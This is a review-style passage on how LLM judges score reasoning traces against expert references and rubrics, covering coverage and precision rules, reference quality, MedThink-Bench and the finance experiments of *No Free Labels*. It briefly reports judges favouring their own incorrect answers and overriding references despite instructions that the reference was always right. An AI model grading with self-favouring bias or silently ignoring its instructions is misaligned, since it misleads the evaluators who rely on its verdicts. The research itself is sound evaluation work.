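In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) use marking schemes worth up to 7 points. For one olympiad problem, the scheme awards 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later parts of the proof. A flawed argument in the last part caps the total at 5, a minor gap loses 1 point, and only stating theorems earns nothing. The judge receives the problem and the proof, usually with the marking scheme, the reference solution or both. Ma and colleagues also varied the instructions. A strict version told the judge to penalise any departure from the scheme, while a flexible one let it award the same points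 for equivalent stages of a different valid proof.

A rubric can also distinguish a missing point from a wrong one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, give the judge one criterion at a time, together with the question, the response and the patient's records up to that date. For most kinds of criteria, the judge decides whether the response meets the criterion (1), partly meets it (0.5), omits it (0) or contradicts it (−0.5). The score is the average of these values on a scale of 0 to 100, with negative totals raised to 0.

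When the 30 models Zhang and colleagues tested had to determine the stage of a cancer, they got 48.2% of the criteria about the decision itself wrong. During the initial work-up, when a doctor decides which examinations a patient needs, omission was the more common failure, at 33.4%. A plain coverage score gives zero for both errors and omissions. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that omits things needs to cover the task better, while one that makes errors needs to interpret the evidence better.

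Another way to penalise errors is to include negative criteria. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, uses the formula

score = max(0, points for positive criteria met − penalty points) / (all available positive points).

The penalties are for faults such as invented citations, irrelevant sources and claims stronger than the evidence allows.

Rubrics can also combine several of these procedures. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, the judge decides whether the trace mentions each issue in a court case and whether it reaches the court's conclusion on that issue. The trace earns 5 points for correctly predicting the court's final order, up to 2 for mentioning the issues, and up to 3 for resolving them correctly.

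### One trace under several rules

Suppose that a 68-year-old man is tired, and the question asks for a diagnosis. The reference answer is iron-deficiency anaemia, and an expert has written five steps:

1. His haemoglobin is low, so he has anaemia.
2. His red blood cells are small, which suggests a lack of iron.
3. His ferritin, a protein that stores iron, is low, which confirms it.
4. At his age, the cause may be hidden bleeding from bowel cancer.
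5. He therefore needs an examination of the bowel with a camera.

A model's trace contains the first three steps. It then mentions bowel cancer but rules it out because the man has no bowel symptoms, and it leaves out the examination. It also contains the false claim that inflammation lowers ferritin, when inflammation tends to raise it. Its final answer is iron-deficiency anaemia.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
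|---|---|---|
| Match the final answer | same diagnosis | correct |
| Strict coverage: the trace must accept the step | 3 / 5 | 0.6 |
| Half a point for the rejected step | 3.5 / 5 | 0.7 |
| Lenient coverage: raising the step is enough | 4 / 5 | 0.8 |
| Half a point off for contradicting a step | (3 − 0.5) / 5 | 0.5 |
| One point off for the false claim | (3 − 1) / 5 | 0.4 |
| Every step must be correct | two wrong steps | fail |

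The model considered cancer, so the step counts under lenient coverage, but it doesn't count under strict coverage because the model didn't agree with the expert that the possibility was serious. An evaluator who cares about patient safety would want the strict score here, but many prompts ask only whether a step "appears" in the trace, which a judge could read either way. The legal rubric avoids this ambiguity by giving separate points for raising a step and for getting it right. Under its point scheme, this trace would get 5 points for the diagnosis, 1.6 for raising four of the five steps and 1.8 for getting three of them right. The total of 8.4 out of 10 is high for a trace that dismissed cancer, because half of the points depend on the final answer.

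The strictest rule requires every step to be correct. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also require a correct final answer. They call the share of traces that pass the "Faithful Reasoning Rate", although it measures correctness, not whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. In their sample of mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B, 388 had a correct answer, and half of those contained at least one wrong step. This rule would fail the anaemia trace even if the trace had left nothing out. It would also pass a trace that made only one of the expert's five points, as long as everything in it was true and the diagnosis was right.

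The false claim about ferritin doesn't affect any of the three coverage scores in the table. Coverage is a form of recall, so it measures how much of the expert's reasoning is in the trace, not how much of the trace is right. With nine more false claims, strict coverage would still be 0.6, provided that none of them contradicted the expert's steps. A model can therefore raise its coverage by writing down everything that might be relevant.

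An evaluator can also penalise added errors by measuring precision, the share of the trace's own steps that are correct. If the anaemia trace is divided into five steps (the three correct ones, the dismissal of cancer and the false claim), its precision is 3/5, or 0.6. Recall is also 0.6, so the F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.6 as well. Nine more false claims would lower precision to 3/14, or 0.21, and F1 to 0.32.

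To measure precision, the judge must check every step in the trace, including steps that have no counterpart in the reference, so it again faces the difficulties of step-level verification. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reasoning about images, counts a step as correct if it is in the reference or if the judge finds it correct anyway. *THINK-Bench* (2025) counts only steps that match the reference. Suppose the anaemia trace also mentions that coeliac disease can cause iron deficiency, which is true but not in the reference. Precision would rise to 4/6 under the *MME-CoT* rule and fall to 3/6 under the *THINK-Bench* rule. The *THINK-Bench* rule is easier to apply, but it penalises a model for including correct steps that the expert left out.

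Qiu and colleagues check the steps against outside sources. Their GPT-4o-based system first sets aside steps that only restate the case, repeat an earlier conclusion or contribute nothing. It then searches the web for each remaining step and decides whether the results support it. The "factuality" score is the share of these steps that are correct, and the "completeness" score measures coverage of the steps in the original case report. The models they tested had factuality scores of around 90% or more but often left out important steps, so either score alone would have been misleading.

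Using negative criteria takes less work than checking every step, but they catch only the errors that someone has thought of. The one-point deduction in the table requires a criterion such as "misinterprets the ferritin result". Xie and colleagues find likely errors by having GPT-5 solve each problem several times and compare its correct and flawed attempts. Broader criteria, such as the one for overclaiming in *EvidenceAgentBench*, cover more errors but leave more to the judge's interpretation.

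### Where the references come from

A coverage score also depends on how the expert divided the reasoning into steps. If the expert had written the first three steps of the anaemia reference as one, the trace would have matched one step out of three, for a strict coverage of 0.33 instead of 0.6, even with the same trace and the same medical content in the reference. Scores based on references by different experts are therefore hard to compare unless the experts followed the same rules about what counts as a step.

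The most direct way to make a reference is to have experts write it. Zhou and colleagues did this with two physicians, and a third settled their disagreements. This method is slow. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, NIST's assessors needed about two and a half hours per query to read the relevant passages and write up to 20 nuggets.

Some researchers extract references from documents that experts wrote for other purposes. For the legal rubrics, Gemini 2.0 Flash turned each Korean court judgment into a tree of the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions, then revised the tree to remove errors. The researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand. Qiu and colleagues took their reference reasoning from the discussion sections of medical case reports. This approach produces many references with little effort, but they contain only what the original writers included. Case reports rarely explain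 why the doctors ordered particular examinations, so Qiu and colleagues couldn't calculate completeness for that task.

Documents can also supply more than one way of solving a problem. *RefGrader* (2025) collects olympiad solutions from an online forum. A model picks out the two to five main ideas in each post and groups the posts that use the same ideas in the same order. At this stage it keeps any genuine attempt, right or wrong, so being in the collection doesn't make a solution a reliable reference. Jiang and colleagues had their annotators write down every possible method, and they score a trace against whichever method it matches best:

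recall = the highest value, over all methods, of (key steps matched) / (key steps in that method).

Such a reference would list undoing the moves one by one among its methods, so the eighteen-move solution to the reflection problem would get full coverage instead of zero.

A common compromise is to have a model draft the reference and people check it. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and the correct answer, and annotators used its explanation to write the key steps, or worked the problem out themselves if the explanation was poor. Zhang and colleagues had three cancer specialists design templates for the criteria. A model helped fill in each patient's details, and the specialists reviewed the resulting 17,688 criteria. Ma and colleagues used marking schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. The remaining 15% or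 so may have had weaknesses that affected the grading, although the human graders were told not to treat the schemes as rigid checklists.

Checking a draft reference is easier than writing one from scratch, but the draft may influence the checker. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that people under time pressure tend to approve what a model suggests. If they do, and the drafting model is similar to the models under test, answers may score higher for resembling the drafting model's writing. NIST's assessors took about an hour per query to edit GPT-4o's draft nuggets, which *The Great Nugget Recall* treats as a sign that they weren't just approving the drafts. That time does suggest care, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a point missing from a draft.

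Dietz proposes reversing the order so that experts go first. They read some anonymised answers in random order, highlight the passages that matter or make notes, and mark each point as something a good answer must have, should have or must avoid. A model then rewords the notes as clear questions and shows which answers each question would match, but it may not add points of its own. This should reduce the influence of a draft, though experts who start from models' answers can still overlook a point that all of those answers lack. Dietz describes a prototype but doesn't report an experiment comparing its references with those made in other ways.

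## Does a reference answer make the judge agree more with experts?

An early test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare two small models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgments. This fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately, without seeing the answers, and was then given its own solution as a reference.

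GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems, but the answers it was grading misled it. Even when it worked out its own solution first, it often copied a mistake from those answers. Writing the reference separately prevented this.

These figures count errors in 20 judgments and don't measure agreement with people. The better-known figure from the same paper, 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human raters, measures how often they preferred the same one of two chatbot answers. It excludes ties, and including them lowers it to 66%.

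In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning categories. They found that 15 had a wrong answer or reached the right one through invalid reasoning. One faulty reference is for a question about the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). It loses a minus sign, gets an area of 0 and concludes that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, so a judge that relied on this reference would reject a correct solution.

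### Finance questions with expert solutions

*No Free Labels*, revised in April 2026, compares judges that have an expert's solution with judges that don't. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to show how the lease affects the accounts for the first nine months. The solution spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, for an expense of $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for nine months.

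Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 MT-Bench questions, with corrected references. Six models from 2024 each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three annotators labelled each response correct, incorrect or not sure, and a response with even one wrong step counted as incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

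Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judge graded every response with no reference, with a reference it wrote itself, and with the human reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotators, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly as a candidate.

| Judge | Could answer: none | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Couldn't answer: none | Couldn't answer: own | Couldn't answer: human |
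|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions the judges couldn't answer, their verdicts without a reference were little better than chance. A reference they had written themselves helped little or not at all, but the human reference raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81. Over all questions, a small judge with human references, Qwen 2.5 7B, had a higher kappa (0.63) than the much stronger GPT-4o had without them (0.47).

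The exact size of the effect is less certain. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 has an interval of ±0.13, and with a reworded prompt it was 0.67. Measured by F1, GPT-4o with a human reference graded about equally well on questions it couldn't answer (0.84) and those it could (0.86). Its kappa was higher on the questions it couldn't answer, at 0.81 compared with 0.59, but this doesn't show that it grades them better, because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, which differs between the two groups.

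Measured by F1, the benefit also looks more concentrated on the questions GPT-4o could not answer. The human reference raised F1 from 0.34 to 0.84 on those questions, but only from 0.83 to 0.86 on the ones it could answer.

The judges also compared pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. This is easier because the judge only has to pick the correct one. On the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa was still only 0.30 without a reference and 0.16 with its own, but 0.83 with a human one.

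### Comparing instead of solving

With the analyst's solution, the judge can compare figures instead of working out the telephone expense itself. Without it, a judge that mistakes the $3,000 payment for the expense will reject the correct answer, and writing its own reference won't help if the reference repeats the mistake. This explains why a judge's own reference could reduce errors on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was able to solve some of the problems, but do almost nothing on questions the judge had got wrong.

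If this explanation is right, it should matter little who wrote a correct reference. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, since only those have a correct GPT-4o solution to use as a reference. They also tried references from unrelated questions, and human references they had edited to include an error and a wrong final answer. The kappas below cover all five judges.

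| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified by people | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The verified GPT-4o references did nearly as well as the human ones, and the intervals around the two figures overlap. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a model can write the references as long as people check them. That would save work on questions the model can answer, but people would still have to write correct references for the questions it gets wrong.

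Human references may raise agreement partly because the annotators used the same reference as the judge. They were told to grade only against it, even if they thought it contained an error. Two readers who check a response against the same text will tend to agree, whether or not the text is right. The verified GPT-4o references also raised agreement, although the annotators hadn't used them, which suggests that sharing a reference explains only a small part of the effect. But it could account for some of the gap between 0.61 and 0.69. A cleaner test would have experts grade without seeing the reference.

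The judge in this experiment gives a verdict on the whole response, taking wrong steps into account, but never reports which of the expert's key points it found. Zhou and colleagues (in medicine) and Ma and colleagues (on proofs) also ran judges with and without expert material, on tasks closer to checking reasoning.

### What a correct reference leaves open

Even with a correct reference, a judge has to decide which differences matter. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) had three judges grade answers to school mathematics problems, given the correct answers, and checked 100 verdicts from each. Gemma 2 27B wrongly accepted answers at a rate of 15% and never wrongly rejected one. GPT-4o had a false rejection rate of 10% and no false acceptances. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a false acceptance rate of 4%. All of these errors were about units, such as whether "12"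 is an acceptable answer when the key says "12 dollars".

Instructions on how to use the reference can matter as much as the reference itself. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models at choosing the response that people had preferred. With a standard prompt, the judges chose correctly 72.3% of the time. Adding a reference by GPT-4o, with little guidance on how to use it, raised this to 74.0%. Accuracy reached 79.1% with a more detailed prompt that told the judges to check facts against the reference and mark down material that went beyond it.

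Shi and colleagues describe the gain as 6.8 points, but some of it comes from better instructions, because their own prompt already scored 73.7% without a reference. The remaining 5.4 points are a fairer estimate of what the reference added. References also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. These results are about people's preferences among chatbot responses, so they don't show that a reference helps a judge find bad reasoning. The instruction to mark down extra material could even make judges worse at that task, since a good trace often contains correct steps that the expert left out.

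### When the reference is wrong

A judge that relies on a reference also repeats its mistakes. In the finance experiment, judges agreed with experts less when given a wrong reference (kappa 0.21) than when given none (0.46), mainly because the judges rejected correct responses that disagreed with the reference. An unrelated reference did not cause this drop, probably because a judge can easily see that it is irrelevant to the question.

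If the judges had followed the wrong references perfectly, kappa would have been about zero, because they would have rejected almost every response, right or wrong. Kappa was somewhat higher, partly because the judges sometimes claimed that a correct response agreed with the reference when it didn't. Most of the correct responses they accepted got through this way. Krumdick and colleagues also saw GPT-4o, and only GPT-4o, notice the error and overrule the reference several times. In one case, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o pointed out the mix-up and marked the response correct, although its prompt stated that the reference was always right.

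Overruling the reference helped there because GPT-4o was right and the reference was wrong. When the reference is right, overruling it brings back the errors it was supposed to prevent.

*Judging Against the Reference* shows how common this behaviour can be when a reference contradicts something the model learned in training. The researchers took factual questions with short answers, replaced the correct reference answer with the name of something else, and asked 13 judges to grade responses that matched either the original answer or the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would accept whichever response matched the reference. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges mostly failed by rejecting responses that matched the new reference.

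Random replacements can be absurd. For example, one gives Joyce John II, who was never a footballer, as the answer to a question about a goalkeeper. When the replacement was wrong but plausible, which is closer to the errors in real answer keys, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. Accuracy hardly fell when the new answer was the one the judges would have given themselves, so they could follow a changed reference but had trouble when it conflicted with what they had learned.

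Prompting helped only a little. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because reasoning gave it more opportunity to use its own knowledge instead of the reference.

*Judging Against the Reference* concludes that more capable judges still have the problem. Its results support this for larger models, but some newer models did far better. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. A version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, while the ordinary version lost 49.3.

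Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found a milder form of the problem in a test on only 50 examples. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.79 with human annotators, who had 0.90 with each other. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was yes. The response also said yes, but it repeated advice from a deliberately absurd passage, such as applying motor oil to the tooth. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This was a mistake as a comparison with the reference, but someone checking whether the reasoning was sound would probably agree with GPT-4o.

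Sun and colleagues warn that stronger models may be worse in this respect. They base this on how badly contradictory passages hurt GPT-5.2's performance when it answered questions itself, and they didn't test it as a judge. GPT-5's results in *Judging Against the Reference* come from actual grading and suggest the opposite, though only for short factual answers.

Judges mostly followed wrong references in the finance experiment but resisted them on factual questions. The difference may depend on how well the judges could answer without a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* found that resistance was strongest for stable, well-known facts and weakest for facts that change quickly. The finance questions were hard, and the edited solutions kept the style of real ones. If this explains the difference, judges are least likely to detect a wrong reference on difficult questions, where they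 depend on the reference most.

Expert references contain errors too. One of the finance solutions that Krumdick and colleagues print divides 183,160,000 by 550,750,000 and gets 33.24%, when the result is 33.26%. This error shouldn't change a verdict, since the annotators accepted rounding differences, but it remained after several rounds of checking.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Judges may also overrate their own responses, which is called self-preference. In the MT-Bench paper, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and an early Claude model gave its own a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues considered the data too limited to settle the question.

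Experts had labelled every response, so Krumdick and colleagues could distinguish a judge's generosity from the quality of the response. On average, judges accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models, with every type of reference. The difference was especially large when they had no reference or one they had written themselves. A human reference reduced both the total number of errors and the difference in how judges treated their own and other models' responses.

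A judge can favour its own answers without recognising its own writing. A model that wrongly puts the telephone expense at $3,000 will give that answer as a candidate, write it into its reference and accept it as a judge. Repeating the same error in each role may explain much of the gap, and would also explain why a correct reference narrows it. Style probably contributes too. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises later research linking self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, so a judge might also favour other models that write like it.

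Model-written references, even verified ones, may bias a judge toward the model that wrote them. If GPT-4o writes the references, judges may find it easier to match them with GPT-4o's responses than with equally good responses from another model. Krumdick and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it for future work.

### One rubric or many separate checks?

An evaluator with expert material must also decide how to present it to the judge. RAND, an American research organisation, compared five ways of doing this in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). An autograder here is a judge that gives a numerical score. The simplest design puts the whole expert rubric in one prompt. In the other four, the judge checks one rubric item at a time, a model rewrites the rubric, a model splits it into weighted criteria, or a program searches for a better prompt.

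Dev and colleagues tested the designs with five models on school essays, answers to biology questions, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. Experts or trained human graders had scored every item. Using the whole rubric was usually best or close to it. On harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with the original rubric, 24% with the split criteria and 44% with the rewritten rubric.

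Grading the biology questions is the closest to checking key points, because each question has its own list of 1 to 22 items. The table gives the average error as a share of the scale.

| Judge | Whole rubric at once | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

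Checking items separately seems to help the smaller models and slightly hurt the larger ones. With only 48 responses, the intervals overlap for every model, though barely for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The report's main claim is that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baselines were weaker models that also used the single rubric, so that figure mostly measures the difference between models rather than the advantage of a simple design over complicated ones. Because every design included the expert rubric in some form, the study can't show how much worse the judges would have been without it.

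### Do current judges still need a reference?

The judges in *No Free Labels* are all from 2024. The April 2026 revision kept them because new candidate models would have required another round of expert labelling, and nobody appears to have rerun the experiment with current judges. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly. A current model would probably answer more of them correctly, and if the pattern in the kappa table holds, references would raise its agreement with experts by less on the same questions.

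Comparing the five judges gives weaker support for this. Over all questions, human references raised kappa by 0.21 for GPT-4o, 0.25 for Yi, 0.36 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.45 for Phi-4. GPT-4o, which answered the most finance questions correctly, gained the least, but Yi answered the fewest correctly and gained the second least, perhaps because it was also bad at using a reference.

A reference may help even a judge that can answer every question. Even on questions they had answered correctly, all five judges had a higher kappa when given human references. One likely reason is that a wrong answer can mislead a judge about a problem it could solve, as happened with GPT-4 on MT-Bench. A worked solution may also show the judge how much explanation the experts expect.

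Stronger models still disagree with experts about how severely to grade. Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to decide how many points to deduct for a particular mistake. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges scored students' mathematics solutions, and none matched the experts' scores more than 38% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 28.7% of the solutions, and GPT-5.2 on 41.1%. In the largest disagreements, the most common problem was that judges gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there, while the experts applied the rubric strictly.

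Other studies from 2026 report high agreement for judges that have a reference, but they don't show how the same judges would do without one. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, Qwen3-32B matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answers to legal questions agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74. It erred almost entirely by rejecting answers that the raters accepted, often because an answer was correct but not specific enough. The human raters in both studies also had the reference answer, and those in the legal study were two of its authors, whose task did not require specialist legal training. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) does examine how reference answers affect recent commercial judges, but no human checked the scores, so it can't show whether references brought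 those judges closer to experts.

Benchmarks also get harder as models improve, because evaluators tend to replace questions that the best models can all answer. The judge often can't answer the new questions either. So even if a current model could grade the 2025 finance questions well without references, evaluators who use it to test the strongest models would probably still need correct references for the hardest questions.

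## Do judges and clinicians agree on which expert steps a trace contains?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a judge can find each of an expert's steps in a medical reasoning trace, a question the finance study did not answer. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, appeared in a journal in December 2025 and provides the most direct medical evidence on this question.

### How MedThink-Bench compares judges with experts

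The benchmark has 500 questions from ten public collections. Medical experts chose questions that take several steps of reasoning and sorted them into ten domains, including pathology, pharmacology, treatment, public health and ethics. Physicians then wrote the steps that lead to each answer.

Zhou and colleagues print one case in full. A 62-year-old patient has been in hospital for a week after a stroke when he develops a fever and a cough, and an X-ray shows a new shadow on one lung. The task is to pick the most likely microorganism from five. The reference has three steps. His temperature and blood count suggest a bacterial infection. Pneumonia that starts a week into a hospital stay probably comes from the hospital. The most common cause of such pneumonia, in a patient who isn't on a ventilator, is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.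 Its trace included the first two steps but not the third, so its coverage score is 2/3.

Every step counts equally, so the trace gets two thirds of the credit even though it misses the step that decides the question. It also loses no credit for calling a normal white-cell count (8,900 per cubic millimetre) slightly elevated.

Twelve models answered the 500 questions, some of them general, such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3, and others medical, such as Google's MedGemma-27B. Medical experts scored the traces. GPT-4o-mini also scored them, once with the expert steps and once without. Zhou and colleagues also tried five metrics of how closely a trace's text resembles the reference. The simpler ones count shared words and phrases, and the others use a language model to recognise similar wording.

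| Method | Correlation with expert scores (Pearson) | Agreement on the ranking of models (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini without expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text-similarity metrics | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

The correlations vary with the model that wrote the traces. Kendall's tau reflects how many pairs of models the judge and the experts ranked in the same order. Twelve models make 66 pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.88 means they ranked 62 pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.06 means they did so for 35, barely more than the 33 expected by chance.

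Without the expert steps, GPT-4o-mini scored every model higher than the experts did. Its average scores were between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 for Med42-70B to 0.76 for MedGemma-27B. With the expert steps, it gave those two models 0.48 and 0.77.

The judge ranks models more reliably than it scores single traces. A correlation of 0.68 means its scores account for less than half of the variation in the experts' scores (0.68² = 0.46). Errors on single traces partly cancel out when a model's score is averaged over 500 traces.

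Grading one model's 500 traces takes the judge 51.8 minutes and the experts 3,708 minutes. The judge saves more time with each additional model tested, because physicians had to write the references only once. At those rates, experts would need about 740 hours to grade all twelve models, while grading with GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.80 per model.

### Which steps did the judge get wrong?

A judge could give a trace the right score while crediting the wrong steps. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report precision and recall, treating the experts' assessments as correct. Precision averaged 0.849 and recall 0.839. F1 ranged from 0.779 for Qwen3-32B's traces to 0.911 for MedGemma-27B's.

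These figures describe the steps that are present, but an evaluator may care more about the missing ones. As a rough estimate from the published numbers, the judge credited about a third of the steps that experts considered missing from MedGemma's traces. This estimate uses the judge's precision of 0.900 and recall of 0.922, and the experts' finding that about 76% of the steps were present. For Med42, whose traces lacked more than half of the steps, the same calculation gives about a sixth.

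Kappa is roughly 0.62 for MedGemma's traces and 0.71 for Med42's, even though MedGemma's have the higher F1 (0.911 compared with 0.847). MedGemma's traces contain so many of the expert steps that a judge that credited every step would reach an F1 of about 0.86 on them. These estimates are rough because the experts' scores are averages over questions, not over steps.

Zhou and colleagues describe an error of each kind. In one, GPT-4o-mini credited a rejected line of reasoning in a trace by Qwen3-32B. In the other, the judge lowered the score for supposedly missing key information, although the experts agreed that the trace contained the essential elements.

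Ten models graded the same traces by Llama-3.3-70B. The seven larger ones gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave averages of 0.70 to 0.89, probably because they answered "yes" too readily. Rewording the prompt had much less effect, moving GPT-4o-mini's average only between 0.54 and 0.57. The larger judges may still have credited different steps despite their similar averages, and the full comparison with experts used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

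### What did the experts count?

The meaning of these correlations depends on what the experts did, which the article describes in two ways. In one passage, experts received the question, the answer, the trace and a grading scheme, and recorded how many steps they themselves thought necessary and how many of those the trace contained. In another, ten medical professionals checked whether each annotated step was present. The July 2025 preprint has the same two descriptions, but the first omits the answer and the grading scheme.

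In the pneumonia case, the two procedures could give different scores. A doctor who counts the necessary steps might require only two: recognising that the infection comes from the hospital, and knowing its usual cause. The trace contains only the first, so it would score 1/2. A doctor who checks the annotated steps has to use all three, and the trace scores 2/3.

If the experts counted their own steps, a correlation of up to 0.87 is impressive. It would mean that traces that cover more of a written reference also tend to seem more complete to clinicians who have worked through the question themselves. That would be evidence for both the references and the judge.

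If the clinicians checked for the annotated steps, the correlation shows only that they and GPT-4o-mini mostly find the same statements in a text. It doesn't test whether the physicians listed the right steps, and working from the same list would itself bring the two sets of scores closer together. The poor result without the expert steps would also mean less, since GPT-4o-mini had to work out the steps itself while the clinicians had the list.

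The other results fit the second description better. To calculate precision and recall for steps, Zhou and colleagues needed expert labels on the same steps that the judge labelled, and experts who counted their own steps wouldn't have produced those. The numbers also fit. Precision and recall for MedGemma imply that the judge credited about 2% more steps than the experts did, and the judge's average score was about 1% higher than theirs. For Med42, the figures are 8% and 6%. This evidence is indirect, but it makes the narrower reading safer.

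The graders weren't independent of the references. The preprint's contribution list credits the same ten people with annotating the data and with the human evaluation, so even experts who counted the necessary steps afresh may have remembered what they or their colleagues had written.

The main text also gives no figure for how closely two experts agree when they grade the same trace, so it's hard to tell whether a second physician would score about 0.87 or much higher.

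### Why did MedGemma-27B score higher than o3?

The experts gave MedGemma-27B the best reasoning score, 0.759, despite its low accuracy (38.4%, compared with 69.2% for o3). In diagnosis, one of the ten domains, MedGemma led o3 by 0.11.

Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning score measures something that accuracy doesn't, such as the two correct steps behind Llama's wrong answer in the pneumonia case. Their check for memorised questions somewhat supports this. MedGemma showed signs of having been trained on about a quarter of the questions, the highest share of any model tested. On 200 questions without such signs, its accuracy fell notably but its reasoning score hardly changed, so memorised answers don't explain its lead in reasoning.

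Physicians also preferred the reasoning with the higher coverage score in a small direct comparison. *MedGuideX* (2026) compares a medical model with 9 billion parameters to GPT-5.0. On a set of clinical cases, the small model's explanations covered 62.8% of the reference steps and GPT-5.0's covered 50.8%. Two physicians then compared explanations for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the small model for completeness 36 times and GPT-5.0 3 times. They also judged the small model's reasoning more valid in 79.3% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The selection of cases favoured the small model, so the size of its lead means little, but the physicians' preferences did match the difference in coverage scores.

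The less favorable explanation is that the score rewards models for writing out the expected steps. OpenAI doesn't release o3's internal reasoning, so the experts could grade only the explanation that came with its answer. A model gets no credit for a step that it works out internally but leaves out of a short explanation. BLEURT, one of the text-similarity metrics, also supports this explanation. By that metric, MedGemma's traces resembled the expert text most of the twelve models' and o3's least.

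Newer models also apply knowledge better than they write it down. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models real laboratory reports and graded the responses against criteria written by physicians. The models averaged 0.165 on criteria that required stating the relevant medical rule and naming a source for it, and 0.366 on criteria that required applying such a rule correctly to the patient. All ten models scored higher on applying rules.

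Asking for more detail also raised scores. Zhao and colleagues prompted two models for concise, normal and detailed responses to 406 scenarios, and the detailed responses were three to four times as long as the concise ones. A longer response may contain more useful medical information, so the higher scores aren't necessarily unfair, but a ranking by coverage partly reflects how much each model writes by default.

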